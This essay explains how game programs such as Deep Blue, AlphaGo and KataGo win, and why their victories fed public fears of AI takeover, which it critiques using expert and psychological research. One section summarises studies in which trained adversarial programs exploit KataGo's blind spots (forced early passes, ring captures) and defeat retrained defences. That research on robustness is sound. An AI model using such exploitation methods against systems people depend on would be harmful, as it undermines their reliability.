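# Why machine victories at games raise fears of robot rebellion, and how experts have answered

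## How game-playing programs win, and which wins caused alarm

Since the 1950s, researchers have written computer programs that play board games, and these programs have overtaken the best human players, first at checkers, then chess, then Go. The programs only choose moves, yet after some of their best-known wins, part of the public asked whether machines would take over from people. When AlphaGo, a program from the Google company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016, Gizmodo relayed a New Scientist report that some South Koreans were wondering what would happen to humans once machines took over. Winning at Go doesn't lead directly to machines taking over, so the worry must come partly from something besides the game.

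Chess is a narrow domain, meaning a task with fixed rules, a fixed set of permitted actions and a clear measure of success. The engineer Claude Shannon chose it for that reason, calling the problem "sharply defined" in both its allowed moves and its goal, checkmate (*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, 1950). An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize, such as the chance of winning. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of an objective. A chess program is therefore an agent, though it acts only on the chessboard. A general-purpose model is an AI system that has learned from broad data and can attempt many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. None of the programs that won the famous matches was a general-purpose model. Robot rebellion, or AI takeover, is the feared event in which machines act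 against people and take control from them.

### Rebellion and three other fears

Not everyone who worries about computers worries about rebellion. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article on artificial intelligence in the October 1964 issue of the business magazine Fortune, began with two stories of rebellion, the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Burck then named three fears, which he considered a complete list, and rebellion was not among them. Computers might cause more unemployment than a free economy could bear. They might become so intelligent that most people sank into a humiliating, inferior role. Or their neat, clean decisions might tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves, including moral and social ones.

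The omission makes sense given what each fear requires. Unemployment requires a machine that does a job more cheaply than a person, and inferiority requires one that is better at something people prize. Handing over decisions does not even require a good machine. Burck took an example from David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler, writing in Science, in which a computer plots a new highway's route from physical factors alone and nobody asks whether the road will make the place ugly. In all of these cases people do the damage, by firing workers, feeling diminished or deferring to the machine. Rebellion requires a machine that acts against people, and a win at checkers is poor evidence for that, though it is evidence of human inferiority at checkers.

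Pollsters have sometimes asked about these fears separately. The British Science Association published a survey in the week of AlphaGo's victory. According to Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, an article for the Future of Life Institute think tank, the survey found that 60% of the public feared AI would take over jobs and 36% feared it would destroy humanity. The second figure doesn't measure fear of rebellion alone, since AI could in principle destroy humanity while following human orders.

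### How a program picks a move

A classical game program looks ahead by listing its legal moves, the opponent's legal replies to each, and its own answers to those, so the possibilities branch like a tree. It then scores the position at the end of each branch, with higher scores being better for the program.

Suppose a game-playing program has two moves, A and B, and looks one reply ahead. After A, the opponent's replies lead to positions that score +4 or −2. After B, they lead to +1 or +2. The opponent will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth −2 and B is worth +1. The program therefore plays B, even though A could lead to +4, the highest score available. Programmers call this rule minimax because the program chooses the move whose minimum score is highest. When it looks further ahead, it applies the same rule one move at a time, working back from the furthest positions to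 the current one.

The program compares only legal moves. Its search tree has no branch for distracting the opponent or tampering with the clock, so it never scores those options. This holds as long as the program can act only by choosing from a list of legal moves.

The scores have to come from somewhere, and in chess they cannot come from playing every line to its end. Shannon worked out why. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. So the program stops after a few moves and estimates. Shannon offered a rough formula for the estimate. In simplified form it reads:

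score = material − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × mobility

Each term is White's figure minus Black's. Material is the total value of the pieces, with a queen worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, a pawn 1 and the king 200. Weak pawns are those that chess players call doubled, backward or isolated, and mobility is the number of legal moves a side has. If White is a knight ahead, has one more doubled pawn than Black and has four more moves to choose from, the position scores 3 − 0.5 + 0.4, or +2.9. The king is worth 200 only so that it outweighs everything else combined. That large value makes the program give up anything to avoid checkmate, which can look to an opponent like determination to win.

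The formula can mislead in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the formula puts White a queen ahead, although that lead will last only one move. Shannon proposed following such lines of play until the position was quiet and only then applying the formula.

### Deep Blue: speed and hand-tuned judgement

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, largely used this scheme on very fast hardware. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a thesis on the match and its aftermath, describes 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors, which together examined an average of 200 million moves a second. Deep Blue's evaluation weighed up to 8,000 features of a position, compared with the handful of terms in Shannon's formula. The IBM team programmed most of these features by hand with advice from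 grandmasters, and changed the weights when practice games exposed a fault.

Deep Blue evaluated positions in detail. For example, it gave credit for a rook at the end of a file (a column of the board), because a rook there controls the squares along the file. It gave less credit if an enemy pawn blocked the file, and less still if another enemy piece guarded that pawn. A central file counted for more than one at the edge. Deep Blue also had an opening book of 4,000 positions from grandmasters and a database of every ending with five or fewer pieces, though no such ending came up in the match.

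In a technical paper on the machine, its builders, among them Hoane and Hsu (2001), attributed its success only partly to speed. They also credited its evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games, and search extensions, which follow some lines of play deeper than others, much as Shannon had recommended for exchanges.

Deep Blue could observe only the state of a chess game, which a member of the IBM team typed in at a keyboard. It could only name a move, and the same person then moved the piece, because the computer stood in a locked room down the hall. It maximized a score that its programmers had put together, so its judgement was theirs and the grandmasters'. Later systems learned their play from rewards, which Deep Blue did not.

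### AlphaGo: learned judgement

This approach failed at Go for years. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, while Go has about 250 and 150. That gives roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences of play in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. Go positions are also hard to judge, and nobody had written a formula for scoring them comparable to Shannon's for chess.

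AlphaGo replaced the formula with two kinds of neural network. A neural network is a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, so the search can ignore most of the 250 moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, which lets the search stop long before the end of the game.

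The DeepMind team first trained a policy network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. In games it had not seen, the network picked the expert's move 57% of the time. The team then made a copy and had it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. After each game, the training made the winner's moves a little more probable and the loser's a little less. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

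This self-play also supplied the training data for the value network. The team had first trained the network on complete games between people, but it memorised how those games ended and judged new positions badly. They then generated 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. After training on these, the network judged new positions almost as accurately as the ones it had trained on.

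During a match, AlphaGo combines the networks with a tree search that simulates many lines of play. At each position, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of earlier visits. For a move with P = 0.4, P / (1 + N) falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after three visits, so the search turns to moves it has visited less unless this move's results have been good. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it with the value network, plays the game out at high speed for a second score, and averages the two. When the search ends, it plays the move it visited most.

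The network trained to imitate people worked better inside this search than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play training narrows on a single best one. The self-play network was still useful because the value network learned from its games.

When AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, and it chose them more selectively. AlphaGo could observe a 19 × 19 board and choose a legal move, but a DeepMind programmer placed the stones in its match against Lee Sedol. Its training rewarded only winning, so a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by a large margin.

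AlphaGo relied on more general methods than Deep Blue, which bears on the public's worry. Deep Blue's 8,000 features were useless for anything except chess, whereas Silver and colleagues stressed that AlphaGo's networks learned through general-purpose methods, and hoped for similar results in other hard domains. Google said in its account of the Seoul match that DeepMind's founders had set out to create general-purpose AI. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told Conn that the design contained nothing radically new, but that the win showed the known techniques "may be more powerful than we thought." Newspaper readers therefore had some grounds for taking the match as a sign of wider progress, although that progress was in the training method, and the trained program itself could not have played checkers.

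### The contests, and the alarm

The contests begin with a checkers program that Arthur Samuel of IBM started work on in the early 1950s. It improved by playing, partly against itself. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) traces checkers programs from Samuel's to the University of Alberta's Chinook, and also describes the quiz machine Watson. The last entry below is Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map in real time, and neither team can see everything the other does. It is far messier than chess but still has fixed rules, permitted actions and a winner.

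| Date | Program and game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By 1964 | Samuel's program, checkers | Consistently beat Samuel |
| 1994 | Chinook, checkers | Became champion by forfeit when Marion Tinsley fell ill after six draws |
| February 1996 | Deep Blue, chess | Won the first game against Kasparov, lost the match 4–2 |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue, chess | Beat Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws |
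| February 2011 | IBM's Watson, the television quiz Jeopardy! | Beat the best human contestants |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, Go | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| August 2017 | OpenAI's bot, Dota 2 | Beat a leading professional one against one |
| April 2019 | OpenAI's team of five bots, Dota 2 | Beat the reigning world champions |

Alarm is easiest to document for Deep Blue and AlphaGo, and it arose even without a decisive win. A half-joking essay in Time treated Deep Blue's victory in a single game in February 1996 as the end of civilization, although Kasparov had gone on to win the match. Deep Blue's 1997 match victory drew more anxious coverage, but Hoekenga recounts that researchers had watched chess programs gain on the champions for years and mostly expected it. Lee beat AlphaGo in the fourth game of their match, and the program had to recover from what Fortune (2016) called a major early mistake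 to win the final game, but neither fact did much to calm people in South Korea.

According to *The AlphaGo shock*, an editorial in Korea JoongAng Daily, AlphaGo caught the public's attention mainly because it could play "just as humans do." On that account, the alarm had less to do with the score than with the apparent thinking behind it. Shannon anticipated this difficulty in 1950. He wrote that people generally suppose good chess takes thought, so a machine that plays it well will force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

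### From a win to an uprising

The conclusion that machines may rise against humanity because one beat a champion rests on several inferences, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right. The first is that skill at one game shows general intelligence. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, doubted this even as the programs grew stronger. In the late 1990s, according to American Scientist, he described the field's achievements as "dumb specialists in small domains."

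The next step is to infer a will from intelligence. AlphaGo had an objective in the technical sense, a number that training increased, but people fear a machine with aims that reach beyond the game and that nobody gave it. Such a machine would be a threat only if its aims conflicted with human interests and it could do harm in pursuing them. To rise up, it would also have to act on that conflict, get past the people who could stop it and take control from them, which would require some means of acting in the world other than naming a move.

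Even if winning at games does not lead to rebellion, a system might still do serious harm. This could happen without general intelligence, or anything worth calling a will, if its designers chose its objective badly and it could act outside the game.

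## How a win is read as general intelligence with aims of its own

Two weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, the American columnist Charles Krauthammer published *Be Afraid* (1997), an essay on what the match meant for humanity. He had also written the half-joking essay in Time about the previous year's match. This time he was serious, and he spelled out inferences that people often leave unstated. His argument has four steps:

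1. The machine played like a human. In the second game, Kasparov aimed for a closed position, in which the pieces stand locked together and there is little to calculate, because computers usually made aimless moves in such positions. Deep Blue slowly squeezed him and won. Grandmasters said they could have taken its play for that of a great human player.
2. Its makers could not say why it chose a move. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, said the system searched billions of possibilities, so nobody could ever know for sure why it had made a particular move.
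3. Complexity may bring autonomy. Human thought, self-awareness and free will arose as brains grew more complex, and Krauthammer saw no reason in principle why silicon could not follow the same path.
4. The rest follows in time. He compared Deep Blue to an ape that has just straightened its back and made its first arrow, and wrote that "only the time frame is in question."

Krauthammer's argument was more careful than his title. He called it "a very big caveat" that Deep Blue had matched humans only at chess. He thought general intelligence might take decades more, and self-awareness and an independent will perhaps a few centuries after that. He also quoted Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, who denied that the machine was an artificial intelligence project at all. Krauthammer feared Deep Blue's distant descendants, which might have logic and a will but no feelings.

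Even so, each step goes beyond what the match can support. Krauthammer treated the second game as a pass in the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to call a machine intelligent if a questioner cannot tell it from a person. That test is hard because the questioner can ask about anything, whereas a chess opponent can only pose chess problems. Krauthammer concluded that computers might one day pass in other areas too, and they can now hold conversations that many people find humanlike. But their developers achieved this by training them on enormous amounts of text, a very different method from Deep Blue's search.

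Campbell's remark meant only that nobody could retrace billions of calculations by hand. His team still knew the rule that selected the move and what the score measured. Krauthammer added that Deep Blue did not always play the same move in the same position, because its processors might exchange results in a slightly different order. He granted that this was not free will but called it a leap beyond the predictability of a calculator. Yet a roulette wheel is also unpredictable, and Deep Blue could only produce a legal chess move, however its processors' timing varied.

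The comparison with the brain is stronger, because if human minds are physical, a machine mind is possible in principle. But Krauthammer went from "possible" in the third step to "predictable" in the fourth, and nothing in the match justifies that change. To make it, he had to assume that skill at chess is an early stage of general ability and that enough ability produces a will.

### From one skill to general ability

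The first of these assumptions works reasonably well for people. Psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone who hears that a new colleague is a chess master can sensibly guess that the colleague will learn accounting quickly too.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet explained why the guess fails for programs. People learn chess by using general abilities, such as planning and studying from books, so their skill is evidence of those abilities, but a programmer can give a machine the same skill without giving it the abilities. Researchers who built chess programs found that neither the programs nor the knowledge behind them carried over to anything except similar board games. Chollet added that when an engineer writes a program to solve one type of IQ question, the only intelligence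 at work is the engineer's. Krauthammer wrote in his Time essay that his ten-year-old son had offered him much the same comfort in 1996, saying that people made the machine, so they were only beating themselves.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks called this mistake "performance versus competence" in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, he observed that people judge from a person's performance of one task how well that person would do at others. They go wrong when they judge machines the same way. In another version of the essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he blamed mistaken predictions for several fears, including that an AI with different values might try to destroy humanity.

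Brooks had already applied the distinction to Kasparov's defeat in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger* (2015). He wrote that chess programs perform better than any human but have nowhere near human competence at chess. A good human player can explain why a type of move is strong and teach the idea to others, while the chess programs he described can only show that a move leads to a part of the search tree where the opponent has worse options. He compared people who concluded from such programs that AI would conquer humanity to people who saw a more efficient car engine and expected warp drive soon.

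Another version of the error is the "first-step fallacy", a term that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI research has been moving along a single line towards general intelligence, so that any improvement, however small, brings that goal closer. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle that kept surprising researchers was common sense, which people use constantly and rarely notice. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) recounts that he already saw signs of stagnation in game playing, translation and problem solving when he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in the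 1960s.

People also tend to judge how hard a task is by how hard they find it themselves. Chess and Go take years of study, so a machine that has mastered them seems bound to manage easier tasks. Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers reach adult level at checkers fairly easily but struggle to match a one-year-old's perception and movement. Evolution has refined those skills for so long that people don't notice the effort they take. On this view, a win at Go shows that Go was easier for machines than people had assumed, but it shows little about how well machines would do at tasks people find easy.

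### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Brooks and Dreyfus argued mainly from how programs work. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported an experiment relevant to the same question, in which they attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and plays far better than any human professional.

The team trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves in these games, so the training rewarded whatever worked against KataGo, whether or not it was good Go.

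Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that Go programs use. The team then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

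They repeated the training against this protected version and found a more serious attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

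KataGo lost less often when it had more time to search, but it still lost most games to the adversary. The team measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of simulated lines of play it follows before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary beat it in 97.3% of games. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

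Yet amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it defeats a program that defeats professionals. A program can therefore beat the best player without being good at the game, let alone intelligent in general. The method is also simple enough for people to copy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

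KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained versions and two defences of their own, and new adversaries beat all of them. For the first defence, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. For the second, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's original design was to blame.

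| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023, attack without a ring | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
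| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

Each defence failed against a newly trained opponent, but the percentages can't be used to rank the versions by safety because the adversaries differ from row to row. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The variations hardly matter to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against them, but what KataGo learned from one variation did not carry over well to the next. The attack without a ring worked because KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and the rule against repeating an earlier position then prevented it from recapturing.

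Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself may never learn to handle positions that its own style of play does not produce.

These results support Brooks's distinction more directly than his own examples do, because they show a gap in competence within the game the program had mastered. Wang and colleagues concede, however, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and KataGo remains far stronger than people in ordinary play. The results offer some reassurance because they weaken the case that a general mind produced the win, but Wang and colleagues warn that similar hidden faults could do great damage in automated trading or self-driving vehicles.

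### Why the inference is less wrong for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model of 2025 or 2026 is closer to Chollet's description of a person than Deep Blue or KataGo is. A single network writes programs, solves mathematical problems and answers questions about photographs, and users can give it tasks its developers never planned for. When such a model does well at mathematics, that is some evidence that it will do well at programming, because much of what it learned applies to both.

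Some of the sceptics' examples are therefore out of date. In 2015, Brooks pointed out that a program that correctly labelled a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy could not tell where in the picture the baby was. Current models can often describe where things are in a picture and how they relate. Mitchell listed the claim that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a "step toward general intelligence" alongside similar claims about Deep Blue and Watson. Her objection holds up well for Deep Blue but is weaker for GPT-3, because developers built models with much broader abilities by extending the same approach.

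Mitchell's other warnings still apply. Researchers often name a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension or language understanding. When a model scores above the human average, the press reports that computers now read better than people. But a model can often score well without the skill by using what Mitchell calls shortcuts, statistical patterns in the test material that lead to correct answers. A developer can also train a model specifically for a famous test, and a high score then resembles Deep Blue's win more than a person's exam result. Wladawsky-Berger considered four of Brooks's seven errors particularly relevant to the AI excitement of 2025. A single success by a general-purpose model is stronger evidence of general ability than one by a game program, but testers still have to check how far that ability extends.

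### From ability to a will

Even if a machine had perfectly general ability, a person would fear a rebellion only if they also believed that the machine wanted something. People come to believe this very easily when they watch a machine play.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained part of the reason in the 1970s, using the example of a chess computer. He distinguished three ways to predict what it will do. We can work from the electrical state of its circuits and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or from its program, assuming it runs as written (the design stance). We can also treat the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance), and predict that it will take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win and "knows" where the pieces are.

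For a human opponent, the only practical approach is the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a player that wants to win. Nobody can follow the circuits during a game, and few people could work through the program, but the intentional stance takes a second and usually gives the right answer. Dennett also described a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, even though no line of the program contained anything like that belief.

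Talk of what a chess computer wants is therefore more than a childish mistake. In Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them. Other philosophers hold that real desires require something more, such as consciousness. The fear of rebellion doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because even on Dennett's view, Deep Blue's desires concerned only chess. Someone using the intentional stance can predict that Deep Blue will protect its king, but has no reason to expect it to protect itself. IBM dismantled the machine after the match, and none of the scores it had computed took that possibility into account. Whether more capable agents would seek their own survival is a separate question, on which researchers disagree.

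The habit is common among experts too. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", his term for giving parts of a program names like GOAL or UNDERSTAND. He suggested that a researcher rename such a part G0034 and see whether anyone still believed it understood anything. Mitchell found the same practice at DeepMind. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke of AlphaGo's "goal" of beating the best players, and David Silver, the lead researcher, said that in one game AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end. Silver was probably describing AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning. DeepMind's engineers know the technical meaning, but newspaper readers may take the phrase literally.

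In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people do this. Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, intentions or character to something that isn't human. Their paper, *On Seeing Human*, traces it to three factors:

- Knowledge of people comes to mind first. Everyone knows from the inside what it is like to be human, so this is the easiest model to apply to anything that looks or acts like a person.
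- People want to understand and predict what they deal with. When something behaves unexpectedly and matters to them, an explanation in terms of intentions gives them a feeling of control.
- People want company. Those who lack human contact are more likely to find a mind in a pet or a gadget.

A championship match strongly engages the first two. For centuries, a chess or Go player's opponent was another person, who made every move for a purpose. The program's choices are also hard to predict, and a good deal depends on them. The need for company probably matters less at a match than with chatbots, which developers often design to be warm and conversational. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a multi-country study, almost 68% of users found a chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike, while 25% found it machinelike. Calling a chatbot humanlike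 is a much weaker claim than crediting it with plans of its own, but *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) warns that users may take humanlike behaviour as a sign of real emotion or intent.

### How surprise is taken for a mind

If Epley and his colleagues are right, people should be most likely to see a mind in a machine when they can't explain what it just did. The famous matches include several examples.

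After losing the second game in 1997, Kasparov spoke of the "hand of God". Krauthammer took this as a thinly veiled suggestion that an IBM programmer had intervened during the game, and added that there was no evidence of it. According to *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?*, Kasparov accused IBM's engineers of cheating and later retracted the charge. He had thus first attributed the machine's humanlike play to a human. He also said, "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm scared."

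A move in the first game of that match may show how badly surprise can mislead. Digital Trends' *As AI gets smarter, humans need to stop being sore losers* recounts that Deep Blue's 44th move baffled Kasparov, who put it down to "superior intelligence", although he won the game soon afterwards. The article says the program had failed to find a useful move and had fallen back on a fail-safe, but it gives no source. The best-known version, in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), relies on an interview with Murray Campbell and attributes the move to a bug. If Campbell's account is right, the world champion saw exceptional intelligence in a move that involved no evaluation. The claim that this shook Kasparov's confidence and led him to lose the match is harder to establish, since he lost the deciding sixth game after playing his opening moves in the wrong order.

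The best-known surprise in Go was AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge than professionals normally would at that stage, and some commentators first suspected a mistake. David Silver later said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo could still select it because its search keeps returning to moves that do well in simulations, even when the policy network rates them as unlikely.

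Move 37 was a good move that the program had calculated, and calling it creative is defensible. Some writers went much further. A Prindle Institute commentary that discusses the move asks who could own the patent to an algorithm that might become creative, intuitive "or at some point, conscious". These are very different things, and the move is evidence of creativity at most.

The retelling has also made the scene more dramatic. Xerxes Minocher's *The technological drama of AI* (2024) draws on Philippe Sormani's close study of the game, which examined how move 37 became a sign of "superhuman intelligence" in the media. Other scholars had misreported when Lee left the table to smoke. He went out before the move was on the board, so he was not reacting to it.

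In the fifth game, observers disagreed about whether an odd move was good. DeepMind's Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, described an early move that looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective, while Fortune reported a major early mistake. Observers can learn from a surprising move that their expectations were wrong, but they need further analysis to learn whether the program found something better or made a mistake.

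Deep Blue had frightened people by playing like a human. Fan Hui, the European Go champion, told Scientific American that he might have taken AlphaGo for a slightly strange but very strong "real person" if nobody had told him otherwise. By the start of 2017, a newer version was winning game after game online with moves unlike anyone else's, and the British Council quotes a player who felt that an "alien intelligence" had arrived. Observers found signs of a mind both in moves that looked human and in moves that did not. If both kinds of play count as evidence, style of play cannot distinguish a program with a mind from one without.

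Some critics make the opposite error, denying that AlphaGo was intelligent because it had no sentience, the capacity to feel. Primož Krašovec (2025) objects to this in *The AI effect today*, and considers AI intelligent in ways that differ from human intelligence. Rebellion is no more likely if he is right, because AlphaGo can be intelligent at Go without feeling anything or having aims outside the game.

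### Interviews about the AlphaGo match

The most direct evidence that ordinary people made these inferences comes from *Us vs. Them*, for which Oh and colleagues (2017) interviewed 22 people about the match between AlphaGo and Lee. They wanted to learn how people understood AI and how their views changed as they followed the match.

The participants tended to refer to AlphaGo as an "other", as though it were comparable to a human being, and feared that it could come to threaten their existence. Oh and colleagues describe the relationship between people and AI as confrontational. These findings fit the sequence from skill to mind to danger, and they come from people's own accounts rather than being inferred from headlines.

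Interviews with 22 people can show that a way of thinking exists and what it sounds like, but not how common it is. If 11 of 22 randomly chosen people expressed dread, the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Interviews about a single match also cannot establish that the match caused the dread, since that would require comparable interviews from before the match or with people who had ignored it. The participants' dread is better evidence of fear than their choice of words, because someone who says that AlphaGo wanted a corner of the board may believe that it has desires or may simply be using the intentional stance, as chess players do.

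The country and the game may also have affected how people reacted. In *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, Mi-seon Maeng (2018) writes that people had long considered Go a field in which humans would always be supreme. Jiyeon Kim (2017), in *알파고 사례 연구*, a Korean case study of AlphaGo, interprets the match as an extended Turing test in which Lee's role was to testify for humanity. Spectators who saw the match that way had reason to feel that more than a game was at stake.

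Many Go players on one online forum treated AlphaGo as something to study and rebuild. Minocher, who criticises studies of AlphaGo, including the one by Oh and colleagues, for overlooking how the playing community responded, analysed more than 800 posts from the mostly North American forum, dating from 2016 to 2020. The players questioned DeepMind's account of its program, worked out what they could learn from its games, and helped build an open alternative, Leela Zero. They had watched the same program win as the 22 people Oh and colleagues interviewed, but they were a self-selected group with a strong interest in Go, so they are no more representative than those interviewees.

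Professional Go commentators in South Korea also use the programs in their work. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026), a study covering ten years of Korean broadcasts, quotes a commentator passing on a program's advice: "It says to block on this side now." The wording still treats the program as someone with an opinion, but the commentator is using the program to explain a move to viewers.

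## Why being outperformed feels like a threat

When Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, he said that even if he became the number one player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated." He was describing a loss of standing, and the remark doesn't suggest he expected AlphaGo or its successors to harm anyone. Psychologists have studied this kind of reaction mostly with robots, using ideas developed to explain hostility between groups of people.

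### Realistic threat and identity threat

Researchers who study relations between groups start from the observation that people distinguish an ingroup, the "us" they identify with, from outgroups. An outgroup can seem to pose a realistic threat, which is a perceived danger to the ingroup's safety, jobs or resources, or an identity threat, which is a perceived danger to its sense of what makes it special. "Realistic" refers to the concrete things at stake, so a fear for one's job counts as a realistic threat even if the job is safe. A chess teacher with a secure post might feel only an identity threat from Deep Blue if she had thought of chess as something only human minds could do well.

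The second idea draws heavily on the work of the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner, who argued that people want their own group to compare well with others and to be distinct from them. Later experiments found that people become more prejudiced when something threatens that distinctness. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) applied both ideas to robots, treating them as a non-living outgroup. The researchers adapted questionnaires about ethnic and national groups, and participants rated five statements for each kind of threat from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One realistic-threat statement was that robots are causing more job losses, and one identity-threat statement was that advances in robotics are "threatening to human uniqueness."

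### Robots that look human and outperform people

For the experiment, the team recruited 311 Americans online. Each watched a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some saw Geminoid HI-2, an android that its engineer built as a copy of himself, with hair, skin and clothes. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Both robots spoke with the same recorded voice.

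The team also varied what participants heard about ability. In one version, the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other, they could do these things, with no comparison to people. Participants then rated robots in general, and said on a scale from 1 to 10 how far they supported robotics research. The average answers were:

| Robot in the video | Claim about its ability | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
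|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android | Can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO | Outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| NAO | Can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Among people who heard that robots outperform humans, those who saw the android felt more threatened than those who saw NAO. The difference was moderate, at about half a standard deviation for realistic threat and slightly more for identity threat. The extra effect of combining human looks with superior ability (the interaction) was much smaller, explaining about 2% of the variation in answers on each threat scale (η² = .02).

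Hearing that robots outperform people did not by itself make participants feel more threatened, although Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected it to. For NAO, both threat scores were slightly lower among participants who heard this, though chance could easily explain the difference. This result fits poorly with the idea that losing to a machine is frightening in itself, particularly since neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo looked human.

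But the experiment doesn't refute that idea. Even the comparison groups heard that robots could play chess and tennis, so they may already have imagined very capable machines. With roughly 80 people per group, the team could have missed a small effect. And hearing a narrator claim that robots are better at chess is a much weaker experience than watching a national champion lose over several days.

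Yogeeswaran and colleagues offer two explanations for the android's effect. One is that films have often shown androids fighting people. The other is that a robot that looks less human may seem more like a tool that people control. They tested neither explanation, but the second suggests that control matters more than skill.

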